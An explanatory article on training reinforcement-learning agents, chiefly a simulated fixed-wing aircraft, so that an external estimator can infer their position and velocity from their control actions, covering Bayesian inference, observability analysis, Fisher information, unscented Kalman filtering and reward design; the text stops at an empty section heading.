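# Training reinforcement-learning agents to reveal their hidden state through their actions

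## How can an agent's actions tell an observer what state it is in?

In machine learning and control engineering, an agent is anything that repeatedly chooses actions based on its situation, such as an autopilot, a card-playing program or a human driver. Because the actions depend on the situation, an observer can often use them to infer facts that the agent never announced. A car that brakes hard or swerves into the next lane has probably met an obstacle. An aircraft that changes course with other traffic nearby has likely seen that traffic, and one that lowers its landing gear is likely close to an airport. *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions* (Enriquez Fernandez and Bird, 2026) gives these as informal examples of information that an agent in effect broadcasts just by acting.

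Enriquez Fernandez and Bird's test case is a small fixed-wing aircraft that must stay near a point on the ground. A second machine has to estimate the aircraft's position and velocity using only its steering commands. An aircraft trained only to stay near the point may do that well, yet its state may still be hard to estimate from its commands, so they add a term to the training reward that grows as the second machine's error shrinks.

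A radio message with the coordinates would do the same job more simply, but a radio link isn't always available. Links work poorly underwater, crowded channels delay or drop messages, and bandwidth is limited. Some operations suffer if the vehicles transmit too much, and two vehicles may share neither hardware nor a language. In *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2018) give the further example of card games such as bridge, where the rules stop partners from telling each other what they hold. They also point out that explicit channels use computation and memory even where designers can have them. In *Post-Training of Vision-Language Agents for Decentralized Autonomous Vehicle Coordination*, Cole (2026) describes self-driving cars that meet at a junction without traffic signals and cannot exchange messages. If their driving policies are trained mainly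 on each car's own safety and comfort, the cars can be so cautious that none of them moves, or two cars can begin conflicting manoeuvres and nearly collide.

### The basic terms

The *agent state* is the set of variables on which the agent bases its action. For the tracking aircraft, these are two numbers for position relative to the target and two for velocity. An *action* is what the agent does at one step. The aircraft picks a bank angle of up to 30 degrees to either side every half second. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a | s) for action a in state s. If the policy is deterministic, one action in each state has probability 1 and the rest have 0.

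*Reinforcement learning* finds a policy by trial and error. The designer defines a *reward*, a number that measures how well the agent is doing at each step. The aircraft's task reward, for instance, is highest directly above the target and falls with distance. A training program runs the agent through many simulated episodes and adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. This procedure does not make the agent's behaviour easy to interpret unless the reward includes a term that encourages it.

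The *observer* is a person or machine outside the agent that sees its actions and infers its state. Since the evidence is usually incomplete, the observer should hold a *belief*, a probability distribution over the agent's possible states, and update it after each action. An *estimator* is an algorithm that turns the sequence of observed actions into an estimate of the state.

### The policy as a measuring instrument

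An agent's policy can serve as a *measurement model*, a function that gives the observations to expect in each state. A thermometer relies on the same kind of function. Its maker knows how high the liquid stands at each temperature, and the user works back from the height to the temperature. A policy gives the actions to expect in each state, so an observer who knows the policy can reason back from the agent's actions to its state. Enriquez Fernandez and Bird consider this one advantage of using actions as observations, because whoever trained the agent already has the measurement model.

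Bayes' rule does the working back. After seeing action a, the observer multiplies the old belief in each state by the probability of a in that state, then rescales so that the beliefs sum to 1:

new belief in s = π(a | s) × old belief in s ÷ (sum of the same product over all states)

Suppose an agent is either "near" or "far" from a target and stays in that state throughout. The observer initially gives each state a probability of 0.5. At every step the agent turns left or right. If its policy turns left half the time in both states, each turn multiplies both probabilities by 0.5, and rescaling them to sum to 1 returns them to 0.5. The observer therefore learns nothing about the state, however many turns it sees.

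Suppose a policy turns left with probability 0.9 when near and 0.2 when far, and the observer initially considers both states equally likely. One left turn gives "near" a weight of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and "far" a weight of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the belief in "near" becomes 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.82. After a second left turn, the weights are 0.405 and 0.02, and the belief rises to about 0.95. If the first turn had been to the right, the belief in "near" would have dropped to about 0.11.

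A single action can mislead the observer. An agent that is far away still turns left one time in five, and when it does so on the first step, the observer wrongly assigns a probability of 0.82 to "near". A far agent makes two misleading turns in a row only 4% of the time, so a longer record tends to correct the error. How quickly it does so depends on the gap between the probabilities of turning left when near and when far. The policy sets these probabilities, so a designer who can choose the policy can control, within limits, how much each action reveals.

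When an agent's policy is deterministic, Bayes' rule reduces to ruling out the states in which the agent would have acted differently. Foerster, Song and colleagues (2019) use this method in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. After each action, their program rules out the possible hands that would have led the acting player to do something else. A player can learn about her own cards this way because her teammate sees them and acts on them.

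Most physical states change while the observer collects evidence, so the observer also needs to know the *dynamics*, the rule that gives the next state, or the probabilities of the possible next states, from the present state and action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the standard procedure, called filtering, which alternates between two steps. The observer first uses the dynamics to update its belief for how the state may have changed since the last observation, then applies Bayes' rule to the new observation. In the two-state example, suppose the agent has a 10% chance of switching state between turns. The belief of 0.82 after one left turn falls to 0.75 before the next observation, and the second left turn raises it to 0.93, compared with 0.95 if the state could not change.

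One command specifies only the aircraft's bank angle, so it normally cannot determine all four numbers in the aircraft's state. But the dynamics connect each state to the next, which lets an estimator combine many commands into one estimate. If the observer is itself an agent, it can then plan as though the estimate were the true state, an approach control engineers call certainty equivalence. Enriquez Fernandez and Bird have this kind of coordination in mind but test only the estimate.

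### What may be hidden, and what the observer sees

Researchers have applied this reasoning to different hidden variables, and those studying one variable have not always followed work on the others. In the aircraft problem, the hidden variable is the aircraft's physical state, its position and velocity, which take continuous values and change at every step. The observer has to keep updating its estimate because older evidence becomes less informative as the aircraft moves.

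Card games involve *private information*. A bridge player's hand, for example, influences every bid, but the partner cannot see it. Tian and colleagues simplify their problem by assuming that this information stays fixed from the start of the game, so each action gives evidence about the same hidden information, as in the near-and-far example.

An agent's *goal* can be hidden as well. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, describe an agent called Alice, who receives a new goal in each episode, and a second agent, Bob, who must infer it by watching her. Bob may know where Alice is but not where she is heading. Seeing her state helps him infer her goal from her actions. For example, a driver's left turn is much stronger evidence of the destination at a fork in the road than in an empty car park. The formula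 covers this case if the policy is written as π(a | s, g), the probability of an action given the visible state s and the hidden goal g.

Everything so far has supposed that the observer sees the actions themselves. Often it sees only their effects. Strouse and colleagues give the example of a robot whose actions are the torques it applies at its joints. A bystander watches the arm move and never sees a torque. Such an observer has to consider every action that could have produced the movement:

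probability of moving from s to s′ under goal g = sum over all actions a of P(s′ | s, a) × π(a | s, g)

Here P(s′ | s, a) stands for the dynamics. An observer who sees only the results of actions loses no information if each action leads to a visibly different result, but can't learn anything from the agent's choice between two actions that lead to the same result.

Enriquez Fernandez and Bird describe the aircraft's steering as a bank angle partly because an outsider can see a bank angle more readily than a turn rate. Their simulated estimator still has an easier task than a person with binoculars would, because it receives the command value directly and the only noise in its observations comes from the randomness of the policy.

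### What the observer must know beforehand

Most of this work assumes that the observer knows the agent's policy and knows the dynamics. Enriquez Fernandez and Bird state both assumptions outright.

An observer that applies Bayes' rule with the wrong policy can become confident in the wrong state. If someone retrains the near-and-far agent so that its two probabilities swap, but the observer keeps using the old policy, a left turn still moves the observer's belief in "near" to 0.82, although the correct figure is now 0.18. A longer run of turns will mostly make the observer surer of the wrong answer. Teams that train together avoid this problem. Foerster and colleagues train all their players centrally and let them act separately afterwards, so every player knows every policy. Tian and colleagues train a neural network on recorded games to predict the hidden information from the actions,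 and retrain it as the policy changes. This gives the observer much the same knowledge without the policy formula.

An observer uses its knowledge of the dynamics to carry its belief about the agent's state from one step to the next. When it sees only the effects of actions, it also uses that knowledge to separate the agent's choices from the physics. For example, a boat may move left because the helmsman steered or because there is a current. *A Bayesian Approach to Policy Recognition and State Representation Learning* (2016), which deals with the related problem of recovering an expert's policy from demonstrations, gives the general reason for fixing the dynamics in advance. If they could vary without limit, a local change in the dynamics could explain any observed movement, so the movement would be no evidence about the policy.

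How reasonable the assumptions are depends on the observer. A fleet operator can copy each aircraft's policy to the others before a mission, and the physics of a banked turn is well understood. A pedestrian in front of an unfamiliar car has no copy of its policy. Sharing policies also makes it easier to retrain the fleet. A common way to coordinate agents that cannot see each other's states is to treat the whole group as one partially observable Markov decision process, a model in which each agent's state includes its beliefs about the others. Enriquez Fernandez and Bird object that changing one agent's task then means retraining all of them, and that the problem grows exponentially with the number of agents. With a separate estimator, the operator can retrain one aircraft and send the new policy to the rest.

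### From reading policies to training readable ones

The idea of acting to be understood predates the aircraft work. Tian and colleagues cite 2013 research by Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa on legible robots, whose behaviour makes their intention easy to infer. By 2018, Tian's group was rewarding learning agents for behaviour that conveyed private information, and Strouse's group was rewarding them for behaviour that conveyed their goals.

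Enriquez Fernandez and Bird approached the subject from control engineering, using an explicit estimator for a physical state that changes over time. Their January 2023 conference paper, *Estimating System State from the Actions of a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, tested whether an estimator could recover an agent's state from its actions, given a policy produced by reinforcement learning. They later wrote that the estimator did not perform well for all the policies tested, even though it had the correct policy to work with.

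Their later work, a 2024 conference paper and the 2026 paper, responds to that result by changing the policy rather than improving the estimator. It trains the agent to act in ways the estimator can read. It is not entirely clear when this change began, because the 2026 paper attributes an early, improvised reward for readable behaviour to the 2023 paper in one passage and to the 2024 paper in another. Either way, the change makes sense only if the difficulty lies in the actions themselves, so that under some policies they lack information that no estimator could recover.

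## When do actions fail to reveal the state?

A thought experiment by Enriquez Fernandez and Bird shows how an aircraft can track its target well and still give an observer almost nothing to work with. A fixed-wing aircraft can't hover, so one high-scoring way to stay near the target is to fly the tightest possible circle around it. The radius of a steady turn is

R = V² ÷ (g tan φ)

where V is the speed, φ the bank angle and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 16 m/s and the maximum bank of 30 degrees, R is 256 ÷ (9.81 × 0.577), or about 45 m. The aircraft completes a lap in just under 18 seconds and issues about 35 steering commands on the way. Apart from the policy's randomness, every one of them is "bank 30 degrees".

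An observer can work out from this record that the aircraft is on the circle, but not where. The commands would be the same at every point on it, so the position estimate could be wrong by up to 90 m, the circle's diameter, and the velocity estimate could point the opposite way. Moving the circle's centre wouldn't help, because a steady turn around any point takes a constant bank angle.

The commands that steer the aircraft onto the circle vary more, and Enriquez Fernandez and Bird expect them to be more informative. An observer with a good estimate when the circling starts can use the dynamics to carry it forward. But if its speed estimate is wrong by 1 m/s, its position error along the path grows by roughly 10 m every ten seconds, and the constant commands provide no information to correct it.

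Powel and Morgansen (2020), in *Empirical Observability Gramian for Stochastic Observability of Nonlinear Systems*, call two states *indistinguishable* if they produce the same outputs at all times under every possible control input. For an agent that follows a known policy, the outputs are its actions. If each sequence of actions has the same probability in both states, the ratio of the probabilities the observer assigns to them never changes, as with the agent that turned left half the time whether near or far. Observability therefore limits every estimator, regardless of its algorithm or computing power.

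### Symmetry and hidden directions

The constant command is one case of a more general problem. Imagine rotating the aircraft's position and velocity together by some angle around the target. The physics of a turn is the same in every compass direction, so if the rotated aircraft receives the same commands, it flies a rotated copy of the original path. Now suppose that the policy ignores compass direction too. With R for the rotation and f for the dynamics, the two conditions are:

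f(R s, a) = R f(s, a) and π(a | R s) = π(a | s)

The first command then has the same probabilities for both aircraft. After the same command, their states are still rotated copies of each other, so the second command also has the same probabilities, and so on for the whole flight. The observer can recover at most three of the four numbers in the state: the distance to the target, the speed, and the angle between the aircraft's heading and the direction of the target. The compass bearing stays hidden, whatever the shape of the path. An approach from the north and the same approach from the east produce the same commands with the same probabilities, so even the informative part of the flight can't reveal the bearing.

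*Continuous Symmetries and Observability Properties in Autonomous Navigation* (Martinelli, 2009) supports this argument with the example of a robot on a flat surface that knows its own speed and turn rate and has a camera that measures the direction of one landmark. The robot has three unknowns, two for position and one for heading. After one measurement, it could be anywhere, with one possible heading at each position. If it moves and measures again, it can distinguish positions on the same line through the landmark, unless it drove straight along that line. However much it drives, it cannot distinguish positions at the same distance from the landmark. The states it cannot distinguish differ along a direction in the state space that Martinelli calls a continuous symmetry. The robot can recover only quantities that stay the same along this direction, which here are its distance from the landmark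 and its heading relative to the landmark.

Brossard, Barrau and Bonnabel (2019) prove a general version in *Exploiting Symmetries to Design EKFs with Consistency Properties for Navigation and SLAM*. If a transformation commutes with the dynamics and leaves the observations unchanged, small movements of the state along it are unobservable, however long the record is. They have physical sensors in mind, so extending their result to a trained policy is an inference, but the theorem's two conditions are the ones above with the policy in place of the sensor.

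Both conditions are necessary to the argument. Whalen and Brennan (2013), in *Observability and Controllability of Nonlinear Networks*, found that networks whose only symmetries are rotational remain observable, so a symmetric system doesn't always have hidden states. Mesbahi, Bu and Mesbahi (2019), in *Nonlinear Observability via Koopman Analysis*, found that symmetry damages observability when the measurements have symmetries that mirror those of the dynamics. Adding more measurements with those symmetries doesn't help.

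The solution is to break the symmetry, and Martinelli gives an example of this too. A drone with a camera and motion sensors watches a single point. Without gravity, rotations about all three axes would stay hidden. Gravity makes "down" different from other directions and breaks two of the three symmetries, which leaves only rotation about the vertical hidden. For the tracking aircraft, the policy has to break the symmetry by responding differently in different compass directions.

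The tracking task's reward depends only on distance, so a policy loses nothing by ignoring compass direction. However, a neural network that takes x and y coordinates as inputs is unlikely to be perfectly symmetric, and the training area, a square 500 m across, isn't the same in every direction either. Enriquez Fernandez and Bird accordingly describe their task-only policy as not precisely unobservable. In practice, the designer therefore wants to know how close each direction is to being hidden.

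### The observability matrix

Control theory has a standard test for linear systems, in which the next state is A times the present state x and the observation is C times x, with A and C as matrices. As *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) explains for continuous time, the test treats successive observations as equations about the same initial state. In discrete time, the first observation is Cx, the second is CAx, the third is CA²x, and so on. Stacking the multipliers gives the *observability matrix* for a state of n numbers:

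O = [C; CA; CA²; …; CAⁿ⁻¹]

The system is observable exactly when this matrix has rank n, meaning it has n independent rows. If the rank is lower, the initial state can change in at least one direction without affecting the observations.

For example, suppose an agent moves along a line at constant speed and issues a command every half second, so its position grows by 0.5 times its speed per step. If its command shifts by 0.01 for each metre of position and ignores speed, the rows C and CA are [0.01, 0] and [0.01, 0.005]. These rows are independent, so two commands determine both position and speed. If the command instead shifts by 0.01 for each metre per second of speed and ignores position, both rows are [0, 0.01]. Every later command then repeats the first, so none reveals the position.

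The matrix's rank shows only whether the actions reveal the full state, while its *singular values* measure how strongly they reveal it. Each singular value is the size of the change in the stacked observations per unit change of state in a particular direction. The values are about 0.0146 and 0.0034 for the agent that responds to position, and about 0.0141 and 0 for the one that responds to speed. A zero singular value corresponds to a hidden direction, which here is position. The smallest computed value is seldom exactly zero, so someone has to choose a cut-off below which values count as zero. *Sensor Selection and State Estimation for Unobservable and Non-Linear System Models* uses 10⁻¹², set by trial and error. Non-zero values also depend on the units, so expressing speed in kilometres per hour would change them but not the rank.

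The aircraft's policy and dynamics are not linear, so Enriquez Fernandez and Bird replace them with linear approximations at each point of the flight. C becomes the policy's gradient, four numbers that each give the change in the expected command per unit change in one state variable. A holds the corresponding derivatives of the dynamics. The matrix has four rows, one for each of four successive commands, so it covers only a second and a half of flight. All four rows use the same policy gradient, although the aircraft travels 24 m in that time.

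### Observability over time

A longer record may determine a state that no short record can. *Uniform observability criteria for linear time-varying systems* (2026) gives an example in which an object moves at constant velocity in several dimensions, and a position sensor measures along directions that may change with time. At a given moment the sensor may cover only north–south and miss east–west. The full state is still observable if the sensor is "persistently exciting", which means roughly that it covers all directions within every time window of some fixed length. No velocity sensor is necessary, because changes in position reveal the velocity.

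Enriquez Fernandez and Bird test a whole flight with the *stripped observability matrix*, which stacks the matrices O₁, O₂, … from successive points along the path. If each point leaves a different direction hidden, the stack can have full rank even though no single matrix does. They found that neither of their policies was fully observable at any single point, so their claims about observability depend on this stack.

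The stack, however, is a shortcut that Goshen-Meskin and Bar-Itzhack (1992) introduced in *Observability analysis of piece-wise constant systems. I. Theory* to simplify the analysis in cases where its use is "legitimate". The total observability matrix multiplies each block by the dynamics that connect the start of the record to that point, so that every row refers to the same initial state. The stack leaves out this multiplication. *In-Flight Alignment Using H ∞ Filter for Strapdown INS on Aircraft* states that the two matrices have the same rank if the dynamics leave unchanged any displacement that is hidden at some point. This condition holds trivially if nothing is hidden at any point. *Lidar SLAM for Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (2022) relies on this for a vehicle that can see at least three known landmarks not in a straight line.

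A circling aircraft doesn't meet the condition. Suppose its policy's command depends only on distance from the target. When the aircraft is north of the target, a small shift north changes the command but a small shift east doesn't. The reverse is true when it is east of the target. The stripped matrix combines the two cases, which makes the whole position look recoverable. But the shift turns as the aircraft flies. If two aircraft start north of the target on the same clockwise circle, one slightly further east with its heading adjusted to match, that one is slightly further south a quarter of a lap later. Both stay at the same distance from the target, so their commands never differ.

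In Enriquez Fernandez and Bird's interpretation, a sequence of states is observable because the hidden direction changes. In this example the hidden direction changes continually, but the bearing can never be recovered because the direction changes in step with the shift. The example is deduced from the definitions and is not a published finding about their policies, and they present the stripped matrix only as an approximate measure. Still, the example shows that full rank in their matrix is weaker evidence of observability than a small estimation error.

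Two other tests avoid the problem. Brossard and colleagues use a matrix that keeps the multiplication by the dynamics, and their proof follows a hidden shift along the path. The first row maps this shift to zero, the dynamics turn it into the corresponding hidden shift at the next point, the next row maps that one to zero, and so on.

The test described by Powel and Morgansen, the *empirical observability Gramian*, needs only a simulator. The analyst raises and lowers each state variable in turn by a small amount ε, simulates the system from each altered start and records how far the outputs move apart. With these differences as the columns of a matrix D(t), the Gramian is

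W = (1 ÷ 4ε²) × ∫ D(t)ᵀ D(t) dt

As before, a smallest eigenvalue near zero means that the actions barely reveal changes to the state along some direction. Every altered start runs through the full dynamics, so the displacement rotates correctly. In the limit of small ε and without random noise, a policy that ignores compass direction would score zero for the hidden rotation.

Powel and Morgansen apply the Gramian to a unicycle, the same simplified model of motion as the aircraft's, with an observer that measures position and must infer heading and speed. When the unicycle is at rest with no control input, the Gramian's smallest singular value is zero, because a parked vehicle's heading doesn't affect its position. Under a constant acceleration the value rises to 2.44, above the 1.68 that they calculate as sufficient for observability. They argue that random disturbances could replace deliberate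 acceleration, although the heading would then be ambiguous by 180 degrees. Whether the vehicle is observable therefore depends on how it moves. Martinelli found something similar when calibrating a two-wheeled robot with a camera. All seven unknowns could be recovered if the robot moved freely, but only four combinations of them could be recovered on circular paths.

An estimator can also report more certainty than its data justify. Many estimators linearise the system around their latest estimate, which shifts with each correction, so the direction hidden at one step no longer lines up with the direction hidden at the next. Brossard and colleagues show that the extended Kalman filter, a widely used estimator of this type, gains spurious information in this way and becomes overconfident. Shen and Leok (2019), in *Geometric Symmetry Reduction of the Unobservable Subspace for Kalman Filtering*,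 describe a robot whose two position coordinates and orientation are all unobservable. In the linearised model only the position stays unobservable, and the filter acts as if it had measured the orientation. A low reported uncertainty about the aircraft's place on its circle would therefore be poor evidence that the commands had revealed it.

### How much one action can reveal

The tests so far treat commands as exact, but a random policy adds noise, and a faint dependence on the state can disappear in it. *Fisher information* takes the noise into account. It measures how strongly the probability of an observed action responds to a small change in the state. Suppose that the policy draws a number u from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ(s) and a fixed spread σ. The slope of the log-probability of u with respect to the state is (u − μ)∇μ ÷ σ², where ∇μ is the gradient of the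 mean. Squaring this slope and averaging over u gives the information in one action:

I(s) = (∇μ)(∇μ)ᵀ ÷ σ²

By the Cramér–Rao bound, the variance of any unbiased estimate of a single unknown is at least 1 divided by the Fisher information.

Enriquez Fernandez and Bird fix σ at about 0.165, or about 5 degrees of bank in near-level flight. Suppose a policy with this σ has a mean that shifts by 0.01 for each metre the agent is displaced in one direction. One action then locates the agent in that direction with a standard error of 0.165 ÷ 0.01, or 16.5 m. A hundred independent actions from the same state would reduce this to 1.65 m, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of actions.

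The aircraft moves while the observer collects a hundred commands. At two commands a second, this takes 50 seconds, in which the aircraft flies 800 m. Each command also gives information in only one direction of the four-dimensional state space, the direction of ∇μ. To estimate all four state variables, the observer needs at least four commands whose gradients, traced back to the same starting state, point in independent directions. If the dynamics contain no unknown disturbances, the information traced back in this way adds up to the Gramian divided by σ². Powel and Morgansen prove the general link between this information and the Gramian, which becomes an equality when the noise is equally strong in every output. That condition holds here because the only output is the command, whose spread is fixed.

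According to the formula, an estimate can be poor either because the policy is noisy, in which case halving σ halves the error, or because the mean command doesn't change with the state, in which case ∇μ is zero and so is the information, however small σ is. A constant control is the simplest example of the second problem. Control *saturation*, where a command has reached its limit, has nearly the same effect. If the steepest bank available is 30 degrees, an observer who sees that bank learns only that the aircraft is in one of the states where the policy commands it.

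Enriquez Fernandez and Bird impose the limit smoothly. The policy draws u, and the aircraft banks at 30 degrees times tanh(u). Tanh is steep near zero and flattens out towards 1 and −1, so the bank is 28.9 degrees at u = 2 and 29.9 degrees at u = 3. Suppose an outside observer can read the bank angle with an error of 1 degree, and μ again shifts by 0.01 per metre. Near level flight, one reading locates the agent to about 17 m. Around u = 3, the same shift in μ barely changes the bank angle, so one reading locates the agent only to about 340 m, which is most of the width of the training area. Enriquez Fernandez and Bird's own estimator avoids this particular loss because it receives u rather than the bank angle. To avoid saturation, they also scale the task reward for a wider orbit, flown at half the maximum bank.

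That wider orbit lets the agent break the symmetry by varying its commands with compass bearing. At 15 degrees of bank and 16 m/s, the orbit's radius is about 97 m, and a lap takes 38 seconds and about 76 commands. Suppose the mean of u rises and falls by 0.08 once per lap, which changes the bank by less than 2 degrees either way. This variation is only half the random spread, so an observer can't determine the bearing from a single command. If we ignore the slight change in the path, an observer who knows the rest of the state can use one full lap of commands to locate the aircraft to about 32 m along the circle, which is 195 m across. Four laps reduce the error to 16 m.

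## How is an observer built into the agent's training?

Enriquez Fernandez and Bird use reinforcement learning to search for a bearing-dependent variation like this, so a designer doesn't have to work out by hand which one helps an estimator most and disturbs the tracking least. They run an estimator inside the training simulator, compare its estimate with the aircraft's true state at every step, and give the agent extra reward when the error is small. After training, the estimator runs on the observer's computer, so the aircraft needs no extra equipment.

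### One step of the simulation

The policy is a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units. It takes the two position and two velocity coordinates and returns μ, the mean of the Gaussian from which the program draws u. Enriquez Fernandez and Bird call u the *pseudocontrol* because the aircraft can't follow it until the tanh function turns it into a bank angle.

Suppose the aircraft is 100 m east of the target and flying north at 16 m/s, so the inputs are 100, 0, 0 and 16. If the network returns a μ of 0.55 and the random draw gives u = 0.60, the aircraft banks left at 54% of the maximum, or 16 degrees, because tanh of 0.60 is about 0.54. The simulator then moves the aircraft forward by half a second, changing its heading at a rate of g tan φ ÷ V. The aircraft flies 8 m and turns about 5 degrees. The simulator stores the heading as an angle, but the policy receives velocity components,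 so its inputs don't jump when the heading passes from 180 to −180 degrees.

Before calculating the task reward and going on to the next step, the program passes u to the estimator, which updates its estimate of the aircraft's position and velocity. Ordinary training does not include this update.

### How the filter corrects its estimate

The estimator is an *unscented Kalman filter*. Like other Kalman filters, it stores its belief as a mean, which serves as the estimate, and a covariance matrix, which describes how uncertain each variable is and how their errors are related. After each step, it updates this belief using the dynamics and the policy, which are both nonlinear. The unscented filter evaluates these functions directly at a few sample states, called *sigma points*, instead of linearising them as the extended Kalman filter does.

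As *Nonlinear Bayesian Estimation* (2017) explains, the filter places these points so that together they have the same mean and covariance as the belief. It then passes each point through the function and computes a new mean and covariance from the results. It usually uses 2n + 1 points for n variables, so the aircraft needs nine. *Integrating Generic Sensor Fusion Algorithms with Sound State Representations* (2011) puts one point at the estimate and the rest one standard deviation (one "sigma") away from it, while the version in *The Kalman Filter* (2016) has parameters that widen the spacing.

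The sigma points are nine hypothetical aircraft. One has exactly the estimated state. If the filter is uncertain by 50 m in each position coordinate and 5 m/s in each velocity component, and the spacing is one standard deviation, four more are 50 m to the north, south, east and west of the first, and the last four differ from it by 5 m/s in one velocity component.

To predict the next state, the filter moves the hypothetical aircraft forward using the known dynamics and the command it expects from the policy. A weighted average of the results gives the predicted state. To correct the prediction, it evaluates the policy network at a set of points around the predicted state and averages the outputs into an expected pseudocontrol, û. The difference between the pseudocontrol the agent actually used, ũ, and this expectation is the *innovation*. The standard update, which *Unscented Kalman Filter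 with a Nonlinear Propagation Model for Navigation Applications* (2025) sets out step by step, shifts the estimate in proportion to it:

new estimate = predicted state + K × (ũ − û)

K = (covariance of state and expected command across the points) ÷ (variance of expected command across the points + σ²)

K, the *Kalman gain*, is large when the expected command varies strongly with the state and small when the policy's random noise, σ², dominates.

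As a one-variable example, suppose the only unknown is the aircraft's distance east of the target, which the filter estimates at 130 m with a standard deviation of 50 m. The true distance is still 100 m. The sigma points are at 80, 130 and 180 m, where the policy's expected pseudocontrols are 0.43, 0.73 and 1.03. With half the weight on each outer point, the covariance between distance and expected pseudocontrol is 15, and the variance of the expected pseudocontrol is 0.09. Adding σ² of 0.027 gives 0.117, so K is about 128 m per unit of pseudocontrol. The observed pseudocontrol was 0.60, or 0.13 less than expected, so the filter moves its estimate 17 m closer to the target, to about 113 m. The error falls from 30 m to 13 m, and the standard deviation from 50 m to 24 m.

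If the policy had the same expected command at all three distances, as in the constant-command problem, the covariance and the gain would be zero, and the observation would not change the filter's estimate. The filter can also miss information in the actions. Suppose the expected command is 0.43 at both 80 m and 180 m but 0.73 at 130 m. An observer who applied Bayes' rule in full would infer from a command of 0.73 that the aircraft is probably near 130 m. The filter's estimate would not change, because the covariance is again zero.

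A single mean and covariance also describe some beliefs badly. An observer who knows only that the aircraft is somewhere on a circle should hold a ring-shaped belief, but the filter's belief always has a single peak. That peak may be at the centre of the ring, where the aircraft never flies. The training therefore rewards actions that this particular filter can use, which is narrower than rewarding the most informative actions.

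### The two rewards

At each time step of length Δt, the agent trained with the estimator receives the sum of two rewards:

task reward = exp(−d² ÷ R₀²) × Δt

estimator reward = exp(−eᵀΣe ÷ R₁²) × Δt

Here d is the distance from the target, e is the list of four differences between the true and estimated state, and Σ is a matrix that weights these differences. Each reward is at most 1 per second. The scale factors R₀ and R₁ determine how quickly the rewards fall as the aircraft moves away from the target or the estimate moves away from the true state. The task-only policy trains on the first reward alone.

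Enriquez Fernandez and Bird choose a starting value for each scale factor by deciding where the reward should equal 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63 (e here is the constant 2.718). For the task reward, they choose the 97 m radius of the half-bank orbit because they want flying any closer to add little reward. This makes R₀ about 144 m. At this starting value, however, the tightest circle still earns 0.91 per second, so the task reward alone still favours it.

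For the estimator, they choose an error of 15, based on their earlier experiments, and initially weight all four variables equally. Solving exp(−15² ÷ R₁²) = 0.63 gives an R₁ of about 22. The reward then depends on the size of the error as follows:

| Size of error | Estimator reward per second |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 |
| 15 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.006 |
| 100 | about 0.000000001 |

In the one-variable example, the correction from 30 m to 13 m would raise the reward from 0.16 to about 0.69 per second.

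The error combines metres with metres per second and weights one of each equally, so an error in velocity lowers the reward only slightly at first. If the estimated position is perfect but both velocity components are wrong by 5 m/s, the reward is still 0.90. The reward soon falls further, because the velocity error adds another 7 m to the position error every second unless the filter corrects it.

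When the filter's position error is large, reducing it barely changes the reward, so the agent has almost nothing to learn from. Halving an error from 100 m to 50 m adds only 0.006 per second to the reward, whereas reducing it from 15 m to 5 m adds 0.32. Many episodes start with errors in this flat region because the simulator sets the filter's first estimate by adding a random error to the true state, with a standard deviation of 50 m in each position coordinate and 5 m/s in each velocity component. The initial position error exceeds 50 m in about six episodes out of ten.

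The agent can still learn despite the flat region, because reinforcement learning also credits an action with later rewards. A command that reduces the error from 100 m to 60 m earns nothing immediately, but it may help the filter reach 10 m half a minute afterwards. The agent has to experience some of these recoveries before it can learn to produce them. A larger R₁ would give more reward for partial recoveries, but less for precision. With an R₁ of 100, the reward would be 0.78 at an error of 50 m, and reducing the error from 15 m to 5 m would add only 0.02.

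Enriquez Fernandez and Bird adjusted both scale factors from these starting values during training. They compared how much the agent received from each reward and aimed for a rough balance in which neither was saturated. The balance matters because the agent maximises the sum of the two rewards, so it can accept a worse position over the target if the estimator reward makes up for the loss.

### Running the training

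Each training episode begins with the aircraft at a random place in the 500 m square, at least one turn radius from the edge. It flies in a random direction at a constant speed between 10 and 20 m/s. The episode lasts 200 seconds, or 400 steps, unless the aircraft leaves the square first. If it leaves, the agent loses the reward it could have earned in the remaining time, but there is no separate penalty.

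The filter's estimate can leave the square even when the aircraft doesn't. Enriquez Fernandez and Bird therefore define the policy's inputs up to 500 m from the target in each direction, twice the distance to the square's edge, to keep the policy valid when the estimate briefly strays outside. But the training data come from the aircraft's own position, and the episode ends as soon as the aircraft crosses the edge, so the network's output beyond the edge is extrapolation. The filter still uses that output as a measurement model.

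The learning algorithm is *soft actor-critic*, which trains a policy (the "actor") and a network (the "critic") that predicts how much reward will follow from an action in a given state. The algorithm adjusts the policy to favour actions for which the critic predicts more reward. "Soft" refers to a bonus for randomness, which encourages the agent to keep trying different actions.

The policy network could also learn its own σ for each state. This often made the control very noisy and the estimates poor, so Enriquez Fernandez and Bird fixed σ at a value that still left enough randomness for exploration. The algorithm's bonus for randomness may have contributed to the noise, though they don't give a cause. Fixing σ also means the agent can't become easier to estimate by acting less randomly, so any improvement has to come from how its mean command varies with its state.

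Training stops when the average total reward over the last 100 episodes reaches a threshold. For the policy trained with the estimator, this is

0.85 × [exp(−45.2² ÷ R₀²) + exp(−15² ÷ R₁²)] × episode duration

The expression in square brackets is the reward the agent would receive per second on the tightest circle at 16 m/s, with an estimation error of 15. The factor of 0.85 allows for the time the aircraft needs to reach the target and the filter needs to converge. The task-only threshold leaves out the second exponential. Because the threshold applies to the sum, a policy can pass with a larger estimation error if it tracks the target well enough to compensate.

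The task-only policy reached its threshold after 2,507 episodes (493,127 steps), and the estimator-trained policy after 6,115 episodes (2,354,219 steps). Enriquez Fernandez and Bird expected the second policy to take longer to train because the combined reward is more complicated. Episodes averaged about 98 seconds in the task-only training and 192 seconds in the training with the estimator, so the task-only aircraft must often have left the square early.

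The stopping rule ensures that both policies meet a standard, but it also gives one of them nearly five times as much training. Training a task-only policy for the same 2.35 million steps would help separate the effect of the estimator reward from that of the extra training. More training might make a task-only policy easier to estimate, or it might produce a steadier circle that is harder to estimate.

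### The measurement model changes during training

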